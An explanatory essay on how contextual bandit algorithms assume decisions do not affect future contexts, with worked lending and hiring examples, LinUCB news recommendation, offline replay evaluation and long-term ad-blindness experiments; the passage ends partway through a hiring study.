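# Why Classical Bandits Ignore Long-Term Feedback Loops

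## What a bandit assumes about the next decision

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it does not know in advance. The learner, usually a computer program, receives a payoff after each choice and tries to collect as much as it can along the way. The subject began in 1933 with an article by William R. Thompson, prompted by the cruelty of running drug trials without shifting patients towards the treatment that seemed to be working. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush had people play a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown random payoff. Gamblers already called the slot machine a one-armed bandit. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020), in *Bandit Algorithms*, tell this history and report that large technology companies now use bandit algorithms for news recommendation, pricing and advert placement.

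Standard bandit algorithms assume that a decision has no effect on the decisions after it. This is close to true for a website choosing where to put its "buy" button, but not for a bank choosing whom to lend to. An applicant who gets a loan and repays it may have a better credit score next year, while an applicant who never gets one may not. If the bank refuses one group more often than another, its refusals can sustain a disparity, which is a difference between groups in an average outcome such as the approval rate or the ability to repay. The standard bandit does not model how its decisions widen or narrow that disparity.

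### One round at a time

The simplest version has a fixed list of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round the learner chooses one action and receives a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize the total. Suppose a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and the right one paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the left averages 4 dollars and the right 2. Ten pulls remain. Pulling left every time exploits what the player already knows. Trying the right lever again will probably cost money, but five pulls are little evidence, and a player who never tries it again won't find out if it is actually better. This trade-off between exploration and exploitation exists because the player sees only the payoff of the lever they pull.

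In most applications, the learner has some information before it decides, called the context. A lender has an applicant's credit score, and a news site has a reader's approximate location and reading history. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each context, such as "approve everyone who scores above 650". In a contextual bandit, the learner repeatedly observes a context, chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. A contextual bandit algorithm starts without a good policy and revises its policy as rewards come in.

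### The standard assumption

In a bandit problem, a decision changes only what the learner knows. One limitation of the framework that Lattimore and Szepesvári list is that today's decisions do not affect tomorrow's choices or rewards, so the learner "never needs to plan for the future". For contextual bandits, the standard assumption is that the learner's actions change neither the distribution of later contexts nor the reward distribution of any action. Under this assumption, refusing an applicant today has no effect on who applies tomorrow or with what score, and an advert is as likely to earn a click on its hundredth showing to the same person as on its first.

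Authors differ in how much they assume beyond this. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, write the part about contexts as an equation:

P(next context | context, action) = P(next context | context)

In a classical bandit, the next context may depend on the current one but not on the learner's actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, makes the stricter assumption that each context is independent of both the action and the previous context. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) requires contexts to be independent of past actions and outcomes, which it calls standard in the literature, and also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of contexts from the start. Part of the justification is that contexts are less interesting to learn about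 when the agent cannot affect them. That is reasonable within the model, but it means the learner takes the make-up of the population as given, and in lending that is a large part of what one would want to know.

Recent theory has relaxed the assumption that contexts are independent over time. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) divides the rounds into blocks and lets the distribution of contexts depend on older history, provided that the distribution stays the same across two consecutive blocks and that contexts do not depend on what happened in the latest block, including the learner's own actions. Even under these weaker conditions, a decision cannot change the contexts that come soon after it.

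### The Markov decision process, and one line of algebra

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and action. A state is like a bandit's context, except that past actions may have changed it. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), Gazi, Guo and colleagues draw causal diagrams of the contextual bandit and the MDP, and only the MDP has an arrow from the action to the next state. They treat the contextual bandit as an MDP that stops after one round. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes an MDP as a chain of contextual bandits in which each context depends on earlier states and actions.

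When actions affect later rewards, a modeller has to decide how much those rewards count. The usual method is to multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, for each round of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one round later and 0.81 if it arrives two rounds later. Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each round. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or ten rounds at γ = 0.9 and two at γ = 0.5.

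Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, set out the equation that defines the best policy in an MDP. It scores each action a in state s as

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the most the learner can expect to collect from s′ onwards. Under the standard assumption P(s′ | s, a) is just P(s′ | s), and the score becomes

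r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′) = r(s, a) + a number that is the same for every action.

When actions do not influence state transitions, expected future value is the same for every action. Adding it to each action's immediate expected reward does not change which action scores highest, so the myopic policy, which always takes the action with the highest immediate expected reward, is optimal at any discount factor. In *Immediate Reward*, a section of a survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling (1996) explains that the agent in this case only has to maximise immediate reward as a function of its current state.

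The added number may differ from one context to the next, so the argument does not need contexts to be independent over time. An ice-cream seller whose sunny days come in runs will do better after a sunny day than after a wet one. But the seller's choices don't affect the weather, so the seller still does best by choosing the right stock for today. Independence makes it easier to prove results about learning, but it isn't needed for the myopic policy to be optimal.

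The assumption about payoffs matters because the formula requires r(s, a) to stay fixed. If an advert becomes less effective with repetition, earlier showings have changed r. A modeller can fix this by including the number of past showings in the state, but then the next state depends on the action and the last step of the algebra fails. Gazi and colleagues note that any problem can be made an MDP by letting the state be the entire history, though the result is usually too large to use. Restless bandits, in which each arm has a state that changes whether or not the learner chooses it, are still called bandits but drop the payoff assumption.

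The argument also takes r as known. A learner that does not know r has one reason to accept less reward today, which is to learn r. A bandit algorithm therefore does take the future into account, but only how its choices affect what it will know. It assumes that the people or places it decides about will be the same whatever it does.

### Why theorists adopt it

Bandit algorithms are attractive partly because they are simple. A bandit learner needs an estimate of the average reward for each context-action pair and a rule for trying actions whose rewards are uncertain. An MDP learner also needs, directly or indirectly, the probability of each next state for every state and action. With ten contexts or states and five actions, the bandit learner needs 50 averages, while the MDP learner needs the same 50 plus 500 transition probabilities.

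This simplicity allows strong guarantees. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best fixed policy would have earned on the same contexts. For arms that give a reward of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities, Lattimore and Szepesvári state that the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve is on the order of the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, a hundred times as many rounds brings about ten times the regret, so the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues quote a bound for an MDP algorithm that also grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. But that bound is also multiplied by the number of states and by the number of rounds in an episode, the stretch after which the process starts again. Six states and episodes of 100 rounds multiply the bound by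 600, though not necessarily the regret in practice.

The same paper tests what happens when the algorithm doesn't match the problem. The researchers used RiverSwim, a small simulated world of six states in which the learner must make a run of correct moves to reach the large reward, and a copy with the same rewards in which the next state is random whatever the learner does. They ran a bandit algorithm and an MDP algorithm of the same family 100 times each in both worlds, and each clearly beat the other in the world it was made for. Using a bandit algorithm on an MDP is the worse mistake, because it may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data, whereas an MDP algorithm on a true bandit problem just learns more slowly.

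Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm that randomly chooses between a bandit method and an MDP method at the start of each episode, based on the current probability that actions don't affect the states. Users who suspect a bandit problem can start with a high probability, which the algorithm then updates from the data. In simulations, the algorithm did nearly as well as the bandit method on bandit problems and the MDP method on MDP problems.

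The bandit assumption also has two practical advantages. Because it implies that an old and a new policy would have met the same contexts, an analyst can use the old policy's records to estimate how the new one would have done. And Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that an algorithm that doesn't model its effect on people cannot plan to manipulate them over a long horizon. For a video recommender, that is a serious argument for the simpler model, even though the model is wrong.

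### A lender and two groups

A small example shows how much a bandit can miss. In each round, a lender approves or refuses a loan for each person in a population, and each person has either a high or a low score. Approving a high scorer earns the lender 0.2 on average, approving a low scorer loses 0.1, and refusing anyone earns nothing. Half of the low scorers who are approved have high scores by the next round, because the loan helped them build a record. No other scores change. At the start, 80% of group A and 40% of group B have high scores.

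The myopic lender approves high scorers because 0.2 is greater than 0, and refuses low scorers because −0.1 is less than 0. Since scores only change through approval, everyone it refuses today is still a low scorer tomorrow, and it refuses them again. Approval rates therefore stay at 80% and 40% forever.

Now give the lender a discount factor and let it plan. A high scorer is worth 0.2 in every round, which adds up to 0.2/(1 − γ). Call W the value of a low scorer whom the lender always approves. Then

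W = −0.1 + γ (½ × 0.2/(1 − γ) + ½ W)

and collecting the W terms gives

W (1 − γ/2) = −0.1 + 0.1 γ/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, which means γ exceeds 0.5. Above that point the planner approves everyone. If γ is read as the chance of continuing to another round, the lender should accept the early loss when it expects more than two rounds with the same person on average. The shares of high scorers then change as follows.

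| Share with a high score | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, everyone approved | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Group B, everyone approved | 40% | 70% | 85% | 92.5% |
| Gap, everyone approved | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Gap, myopic lender | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |

Like the myopic lender, the planner maximizes profit and gives group B no special weight. The gap closes because lending to low scorers is profitable over time and group B has more of them. This depends on how often approved low scorers improve. If only one in ten improved, the planner would need a discount factor above 0.83 to lend to them. If none improved, the problem would be a true bandit, and the planner and the myopic lender would make the same decisions. In credit-score models where a default also lowers a score, approving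 everyone can leave a group worse off.

Common tests of fairness would not detect the difference either, because the myopic lender applies one rule to both groups and treats equal scores equally. If the applicants are taken as the arms and judged by immediate reward, the lender also meets a definition that Nashed and colleagues describe from the bandit literature, under which an algorithm must always favour a better arm over a worse one. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a counterpart for MDPs, in which an algorithm may favour one action over another only if the favoured action has a higher long-run value. With γ above 0.5, the myopic lender fails that test every time it refuses a low scorer. Weaker versions of the test exist because a learner that must satisfy it exactly needs exponential time to approach the best policy.

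### Regret and policy regret

The myopic lender has zero regret. A low scorer had a low score in all ten rounds, and on the contexts that occurred, no policy does better than refusing every time. Approving everyone would have lost 1.0 on those same contexts.

Policy regret is the difference between the reward the best fixed policy would have earned if followed from the start and the reward the learner actually earned. Under a policy of approving everyone, a person who starts with a low score still has it in round t with probability ½ to the power t − 1. The lender's expected reward from that person is −0.1 in the first round, 0.05 in the second and 0.125 in the third, and it approaches 0.2 in later rounds. The running total turns positive in round three and reaches about 1.40 after ten rounds. The myopic lender earned nothing from low scorers, so its policy regret is about 1.40 for each of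 them. Averaged over all members of each group, the regret is 0.28 for group A and 0.84 for group B, which has a larger share of low scorers.

Ordinary regret even ranks the two lenders in the wrong order. For each person who starts with a low score, a lender that approves everyone has about two low-score rounds on average before the score improves. Each of those rounds adds 0.1 to its regret, for a total of 0.20, so it ranks as the worse lender.

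Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) because of this kind of failure. Their setting is harsher than lending, because payoffs may come from an adversary, an environment with no fixed pattern that may respond to everything the player has done. Some well-known algorithms have regret bounds that hold even there, but these bounds don't guarantee protection against feedback loops. They compare the player with a rival who plays a different sequence of actions while the environment keeps responding to the original player's actions, which is a position no one could be in. A player can therefore keep this regret low either by playing well or by causing the environment to make every action pay badly, so that no rival looks better.

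Contextual bandits have the same gap because of how contexts are treated. A guarantee may hold for any sequence of contexts, including one produced by the learner's own decisions, but it still does not count the better contexts that another policy would have produced. *Associative Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, 2017), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining that uses an older name for contextual bandits, notes that authors typically assume that actions do not affect the inputs. Even authors who do not assume this need not have their algorithms model the connection. Lattimore and Szepesvári similarly remark that although theorists of adversarial bandits drop nearly every assumption about rewards, their definition of regret still assumes a stationary world because it compares the learner only with constant choices.

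No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment whose losses depend only on the player's first action. If that action was y, which the player had some chance of choosing, every later round has a loss of 1 whatever the player does. Otherwise, every round has a loss of 0. The player's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round. But its expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it might start with y, while always playing another action would have given a total loss of 0.

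If the environment's memory covers only the last m rounds, the player can adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm by holding each action it picks for a block of more than m rounds. The player then gives the algorithm the block's average result as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment's memory contains only the current action, so the player sees what a constant policy would have earned. This method weakens the guarantee, because a regret bound that grew with the square root of the number of rounds becomes a policy-regret bound that grows with the two-thirds power. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

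The loan example falls outside this theorem because one good loan raises a score permanently. It is also far from the impossible case, because refusing low scorers early doesn't prevent the lender from approving them later. If the delay is short, the lender loses only about 0.2 for each round it waits.

### Population feedback and data feedback

A lender's decisions can create two kinds of feedback. In population feedback, they change the people or places the lender later makes decisions about, as when a loan turns a low scorer into a high scorer. In data feedback, they determine which outcomes the lender sees and so what it learns. A lender that refuses all low scorers never sees one repay. The film example in *Bandit Algorithms* is data feedback. If Netflix never recommends a film, few people watch it, and the company has little data about whether they would have liked it.

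Gilbert and colleagues call these control feedback and behavioral feedback. Control feedback is the loop between a policy and its environment. Their simplest example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, switches the furnace, and so changes the next reading. Behavioral feedback is the loop of trial and error, in which a learner revises its policy based on the rewards its own actions brought. They say the contextual bandit framework includes behavioral feedback but not control feedback. A bandit running the thermostat would read the temperature and switch the furnace, but in its model the furnace would have no effect on later temperatures.

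To tell the loops apart, imagine that the lender knows the true averages, 0.2 and −0.1. Data feedback no longer matters because there is nothing left to learn, but the myopic lender still refuses the same people, and the gap stays at 40 points. If instead scores never change and low scorers really earn the lender 0.05, but an unlucky start has convinced it that they lose money, the refusals come from data feedback alone, and some trial loans will end them. Exploration corrects data feedback, which is the problem bandit theory exists to solve. However much it explores, a bandit learner won't discover that approving someone today improves their score tomorrow, because it does not estimate that link.

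Reuel and Ma give a case in which population feedback removes options. If a video platform's algorithm promotes white creators over minority creators, the minority creators may leave for lack of exposure, making the platform's content more uniform. A classical bandit model of the platform treats the creators as a fixed set of arms, so it cannot account for their leaving.

The assumption removes population feedback from the model, but the feedback still changes the population. Suppose the lender uses a common exploration rule and decides one application in ten by coin toss. One low scorer in twenty then gets a loan each round, half of those improve, and the 40-point gap shrinks by 2.5% a round. The gap halves in about 27 rounds, whereas the planner halves it in one. The lender's records show a slowly rising share of high scorers, which its model can represent only as a change in who is applying.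 Gilbert and colleagues call such shifts exogenous feedback, meaning that the domain changes in response to the system through channels outside the system's specification. They conclude that choosing a bandit puts all of the environment's dynamics in that category. They recommend that designers write down their best guess about those dynamics before deployment, along with a plan for monitoring the system that makes up for what the model leaves out.

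## Choosing news stories and search ads

A busy website is one of the better places to use a bandit. In 2009, a panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one news story for each visitor. Editors refreshed a pool of articles every hour, and a program chose which one to highlight. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) modelled this choice as a contextual bandit in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*.

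The context described the visitor, starting with more than 1,000 yes-or-no features covering gender, age band, location and past activity on Yahoo's sites. The researchers compressed these into six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five clusters of readers, and the sixth was a constant. The action was the article to highlight, and the reward was 1 if the visitor clicked on it and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward was its click rate. Earlier recommendations can affect a visitor's past activity on Yahoo's sites, but the model takes that activity as given.

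### How LinUCB scores an article

The algorithm they proposed, LinUCB, assumes that an article's click rate is a weighted sum of the visitor's six numbers, with separate weights for each article. For every article in the pool it computes

score = xᵀθ + α √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

and shows the article with the highest score. Here x is the visitor's six numbers and θ is the current estimate of the article's weights. A is a matrix that starts as the identity and grows by xxᵀ each time a visitor with context x sees the article. The first term is the estimated click rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as more visitors like this one see the article, and α sets how large the bonus is.

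When x is just the number 1, all visitors look the same. After n showings, the estimate is clicks/(n + 1) and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). With α = 0.2, an established article with 5 clicks in 99 showings scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A new article with no clicks in 3 showings scores 0 + 0.10 = 0.10, so the algorithm shows the new one. If the new article still has no clicks after 8 showings, its score is about 0.067 and the algorithm returns to the established one. Apart from the bonus, which encourages it to gather information, LinUCB is myopic, which is the right policy if choices don't affect later visitors.

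Li and colleagues compared LinUCB with a context-free bandit called ε-greedy, which shows a random article a small fraction of the time and otherwise shows the one with the highest click rate so far. They used about 36 million events from one week in May 2009 and assumed that the site would learn on part of its traffic, then use the resulting estimates on the rest without exploring. On the traffic without exploration, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy. Most of this gain came from information about the visitor. ε-greedy gained 10.8% when given the same contexts, while a context-free algorithm with an uncertainty bonus gained nothing. Exploration mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares some weights across articles was 20% ahead of context-free ε-greedy.

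### Replaying old traffic

The researchers produced those figures by replaying a log, without having the algorithms serve live visitors. The log came from a small share of traffic in which Yahoo had picked articles at random. The method goes through the log one event at a time, gives the new algorithm the visitor's context, and has it choose an article. If it chooses the article that the visitor actually saw, the event counts, and the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise the method discards the event.

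If the pool holds K articles and the log's choices were uniformly random, the algorithm's choice matches the logged one with probability 1/K, so about one event in K is usable. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) uses about 40 million logged events with about 20 articles in the pool at any moment, which leaves roughly 2 million usable events. With a pool of that size, evaluating an algorithm over a million rounds would take about 20 million logged events.

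The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimate is right on average. The proof shows that every possible history, or sequence of contexts, choices and rewards, is as likely in the replay as in a live run of the algorithm. It uses induction on the length of the history.

An empty history has probability 1 in both cases. Now suppose that the claim holds for histories of t − 1 events, and consider the next event that the replay keeps. Write x for its context and r for the rewards that the visitor would give each article. The log chose its article without regard to x or r, so whatever the algorithm picks, the match has probability 1/K:

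P(x, r, and the event is kept) = P(x, r) × 1/K

Dividing by the overall probability of keeping an event, also 1/K, gives P(x, r). Discarding events therefore doesn't change the mix of visitors. The probability of the longer history is then

P(history so far) × P(x, r) × P(the algorithm picks a | x, history so far)

for the replay and for the live run alike, which completes the induction.

The proof needs the standard assumption for the middle factor, P(x, r), because that factor doesn't depend on the history. When the new algorithm runs live, the next visitor arrives after its choices, while the next visitor in the log arrived after random choices. These visitors are interchangeable only if neither set of choices affected who came or what they would click on.

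Replay evaluation can fail most obviously when people visit repeatedly. A good algorithm keeps showing the leading article, so a person who opens the page six times in an afternoon sees it six times and probably tires of it. In the random log, the same person saw a mixture of articles. The replay would then count clicks from people who hadn't already seen the article, and overstate how well the algorithm would do.

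In the 2011 paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who return to a site do not behave independently, and write "We finesse away this last issue." They counted consecutive views of the same article by one person as a single view. They then compared the replay with a live group of visitors over the same ten days, and the click rates agreed closely, both for individual articles and for each day's total. This is good evidence that replay can predict clicks per distinct view, but weaker evidence about carry-over, because this counting removes the repeat views in which boredom would have shown up.

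Even when the assumption holds, an unbiased estimate can be inaccurate in any one run. The same paper gives the example of an algorithm that uses the first visitor to choose, with even odds, which of two articles to show forever. One article always earns a click and the other never does, so the correct average is 0.5, but every replay returns 0 or 1. Results for ordinary algorithms vary much less. Over 100 replays on random halves of a log, LinUCB's click rate had a standard deviation just over 1% of its mean.

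### Google's test of what people learn

Google's search-ads group tested the assumption directly by studying whether seeing many or poor ads changes how willing people are to click on later ones. The researchers call it ads blindness when people learn to ignore ads and ads sightedness when they learn to notice them. In the terms of the previous section, this is population feedback, because the reward for showing the same ad to the same person depends on what that person saw before.

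A long experiment with two groups is not enough to isolate learned effects. Doubling the number of ads changes the click rate immediately, since the extra ads are probably less relevant, and this immediate effect drifts with the season and other changes to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that learned effects are often much smaller than immediate ones, and that separating the two by modelling was practically impossible.

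To solve this, they randomly assigned browser cookies, which stand in for people, to two groups and first checked that the groups behaved alike under identical conditions. For about three months, one group got the changed system while the other kept the old one. Then both groups got the same system again. Suppose that in this last period the control group clicks on 5% of ads and the group that had seen more ads clicks on 4.6%. Both groups now see the same ads, so the difference must come from what the second group experienced during the earlier three months.

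This design gives no answer until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a third set of cookies that got the changed system for one day. They drew a new set every day from a large pool that otherwise kept the old system. On any day during the three months, the long-exposed group and the one-day group saw the same kind of page, so the gap between their click rates measured how much the long-exposed group had learned so far. For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, the gap moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at the same rate for all ten. The direction depended on the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked on, which drove both blindness and sightedness, according to Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) in *Focus on the Long-Term*.

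Google acted on these results by changing its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term impact of showing a given ad, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The essayist Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, reproduces the published results of one of these launches, which Google extended to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. Click rates rose at once relative to a group that kept the old ad load, because the remaining ads were better, and kept rising as people learned. The cohort with the longest exposure ended with a click rate more than 18% above the comparison group's. That figure measures clicks per ad and combines the immediate and learned effects. The researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or the number of tasks each user brought to the search engine.

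They estimated that the cuts would raise revenue in the long run. Gwern finds this hard to reconcile with the click rates, because half as many ads at 1.18 times the click rate would bring in only 59% of the old revenue. He infers that people must have searched much more. But the 18% comes from one launch and the 50% from the whole series, so the calculation probably understates the total rise in click rate. It also holds the price per click fixed, and that price may have risen if Google mostly dropped cheap ads.

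A bandit that chose the number of ads to maximize revenue per search would not have favored this cut, because each extra ad brings in some immediate revenue.

### How often short tests mislead

Other companies have also found carry-over, though its size varies a lot. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) used a version of Google's design with about a million members in each long-exposed group. After three months, the learned effect of denser ads was real but much smaller than the immediate effect. Daily users adapted quickly, while infrequent visitors were still changing when the analysis ended.

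Listeners to Pandora, a music-streaming service, reacted more strongly. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly varied the number of ads per hour. In the results Gwern quotes, which cover 34 million listeners over 21 months, each additional ad per hour cut listening time by about 2%, and about 41% of the loss came from people who stopped listening altogether.

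The broadest recent evidence comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report by experts from 15 online platforms, written after a day-long workshop. Participants agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between a short test and a long one. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them, though two months isn't very long. The report also cites a 2025 analysis by Goli and colleagues of a Pandora experiment, in which the effects of ad load after a year could be more than double those at two months. The same analysis found that statistical methods applied to ordinary usage records, without randomization, often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

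Changes that affect content quality can have opposite effects in the short and long term. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

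The speed of these effects matters as well as their size. Participants estimated that, on social media, the effect of ranking changes on the number of daily users has a half-life of around a month. If such an effect builds up along an exponential curve, a two-week test captures about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%. A bandit that learns from clicks measures only what happens within minutes.

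### When the assumption is good enough

Whether carry-over matters depends on how often the same person comes back. Suppose one article earns 5 more clicks per 1,000 views than another, but each showing lowers clicks by 0.1 per 1,000 on every later visit by the same reader. With 10 later visits, the loss is 1 click per 1,000 and the first article is still the better choice. With 100 later visits, the loss is 10 and it is the worse choice. The break-even point is 50 visits. A site whose visitors rarely return can ignore a small carry-over that would matter to a service people use every day.

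Ignoring long-term effects was probably safe for Yahoo's news panel. Its articles went stale quickly, so a reader who returned the next day chose from different ones. Editors also selected every article in the pool, which left the algorithm little opportunity to sacrifice quality for clicks. Platforms where anyone can upload lack that protection, and even editorial selection doesn't stop recommendations from changing the tastes of listeners or viewers.

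Plotting the click rate against the number of times a person has already seen an ad can't establish fatigue on its own, because people with long histories differ from people with short ones. In *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), the 25% of impressions shown to users who had seen the fewest before produced nearly half of all clicks. Fatigue may explain this, but the pattern could appear even if no one ever tired of an ad.

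A proper check of a policy's long-term effects needs random assignment by person, kept fixed for months. The May 2009 log behind the LinUCB results can't be used for this, because the site decided separately at each page view whether a visitor would get random articles. In a suitable test, one group gets the new policy and the other the old one, then both get the same policy and the tester compares them. Clicks per person assigned are a safer measure than clicks per visit, since people who have left make no visits. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment that kept each user in the same group for 78 days to capture learning.

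*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a less demanding version with three groups, in which the third switches to the new system halfway through. In the second half, the difference between the early and late starters is the learned effect. The paper also proposes measuring how the gap between treatment and control changes during an ordinary test. This needs no extra groups and detects smaller effects, but a seasonal change can look like learning. In the paper's example, Microsoft changed a button on msn.com to open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, apparently because people kept pressing it in confusion, and the gain shrank day by day until Microsoft stopped the test.

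All of these designs can miss some carry-over. A person who clears their cookies may come back in the other group, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Assignment by person also misses effects that pass between people, such as when readers stop sharing links to a site. Gwern dealt with this by randomizing time instead, turning banner ads on or off for the whole site in two-day blocks over 288 days, and estimated that showing the ads to every reader would reduce traffic by about 14%. But two-day blocks are too short to measure habits that take months to form.

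## Hiring, where a learner sees only the people it picks

Hiring can satisfy the standard assumption exactly and still produce a lasting disparity. Suppose every vacancy attracts new applicants from the same population, and nobody's ability depends on who got earlier jobs. There is then no population feedback, but there is still data feedback, because an employer sees the performance only of the people it hires. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that data feedback alone can exclude an equally able group, even when no employer is prejudiced.

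### An unlucky start

In the model, a series of firms hire one worker each. Every firm sees a fixed number of majority and minority candidates, and each candidate has observable characteristics, such as a test score. A worker's skill is the score times some weight, plus an unpredictable amount, and firms see it only after hiring the worker. The firms don't know the weight, so they estimate it from everyone hired so far. They estimate it separately for each group, because an exam mark or a recommendation letter may mean different things in different groups, but the true weights are equal. Since each firm hires only once, it gains nothing from experimenting and takes the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

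Suppose scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the true weight is 1, and the unpredictable part of skill also has a standard deviation of 2. The first two minority workers each have a score of 3, but their skills turn out to be 0 and 2. Luck at least this bad happens about 8% of the time. The firms' method, ridge regression, multiplies each worker's score by their skill, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared scores plus a small constant, here 1:

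(3 × 0 + 3 × 2) / (9 + 9 + 1) = 6/19 ≈ 0.32

The firms now value a minority candidate's score at about a third of its worth. If their estimate for the majority is accurate, a minority candidate with an outstanding score of 9 looks slightly worse to them than an average majority candidate.

Whether the firms recover depends on how many majority candidates apply. With one candidate from each group per vacancy, the minority candidate still gets about one job in six, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak. Each of these hires adds an observation and tends to pull the estimate back towards 1. With ten majority candidates, at least one is nearly always good, and a single minority candidate gets the job about once in 200,000 vacancies. Komiyama and Noda use the term "perpetual underestimation" for the extreme case, in which no firm ever hires from the minority group again.

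They prove that with one candidate from each group, expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of firms, apart from logarithmic factors. Recovery is slower when candidates vary less relative to their average score. If that average goes from 1.5 to 3 standard deviations above zero, the constant in the bound becomes about 50 times larger. They also consider one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per vacancy, where N is the number of firms. For a million firms, 20 majority candidates are enough to meet this condition. The probability of perpetual underestimation then has a lower bound that depends on N only through logarithms, and expected regret grows roughly in proportion to N. In simulations with 1,000 firms and two minority candidates per vacancy, perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent with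 10, 30 and 100.

Regret understates what the excluded group loses. With ten majority candidates and one minority candidate of equal ability on average, the minority candidate is the best of the eleven for one vacancy in eleven. Firms that exclude the minority group lose something only in those rounds, but the group gets no jobs at all. A larger majority makes exclusion more likely and reduces the firms' loss from it.

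### Subsidies and shortlists

A subsidy can make myopic firms explore. For each candidate, the government calculates the highest skill consistent with the data so far and pays the firm, if it hires that candidate, the difference between that and the firm's own prediction. The firm then does best by hiring the candidate with the most optimistic estimate, which is the rule LinUCB applies to news articles. Regret and the total subsidy both grow with the square root of N, even when the groups are unequal in size, and the payments never stop entirely.

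Komiyama and Noda also propose a hybrid that ends the subsidy for a candidate once uncertainty about their skill falls below a threshold. By then, firms have enough data that ordinary variation among candidates provides the needed exploration. Regret still grows with the square root of N, but the total subsidy grows only logarithmically. In their simulations, the hybrid cost much less than the permanent subsidy and also had lower regret.

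A rule about who gets interviewed needs no money. The Rooney Rule, which began with senior jobs in the American National Football League, requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something extra about each. Without the rule, both finalists may always come from the majority, and regret again grows in proportion to N. With the rule, a minority finalist whose predicted skill is low can still interview well enough to get the job, and firms learn from the hire. The rule works well only if interviews are informative.

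Firms under the rule keep losing a constant amount per vacancy, compared with firms that know the true weights and may interview anyone, because the second-best of many majority candidates is often better than the only minority candidate. In simulations, keeping the rule permanently led to higher regret than having no rule. Applying it for 100 rounds and then dropping it gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

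### Screening applicants at a large firm

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested exploration on 88,666 real applications to a Fortune 500 company, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters reject about 95% of applicants based on their online applications, and about 10% of the interviews that follow lead to a hire.

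The researchers trained two algorithms on applicants from 2016 and 2017 and had them choose whom to interview from the nearly 40,000 who applied later. Both predict the probability that an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed, and both add new outcomes to their data after every 100 applicants. The supervised-learning algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted probabilities. The exploring algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus like LinUCB's to each prediction, and the bonus is larger for people whose education, work history or other characteristics are rare in the data. The company selected 2,275 of these later applicants for interviews, and each algorithm had to select the same number.

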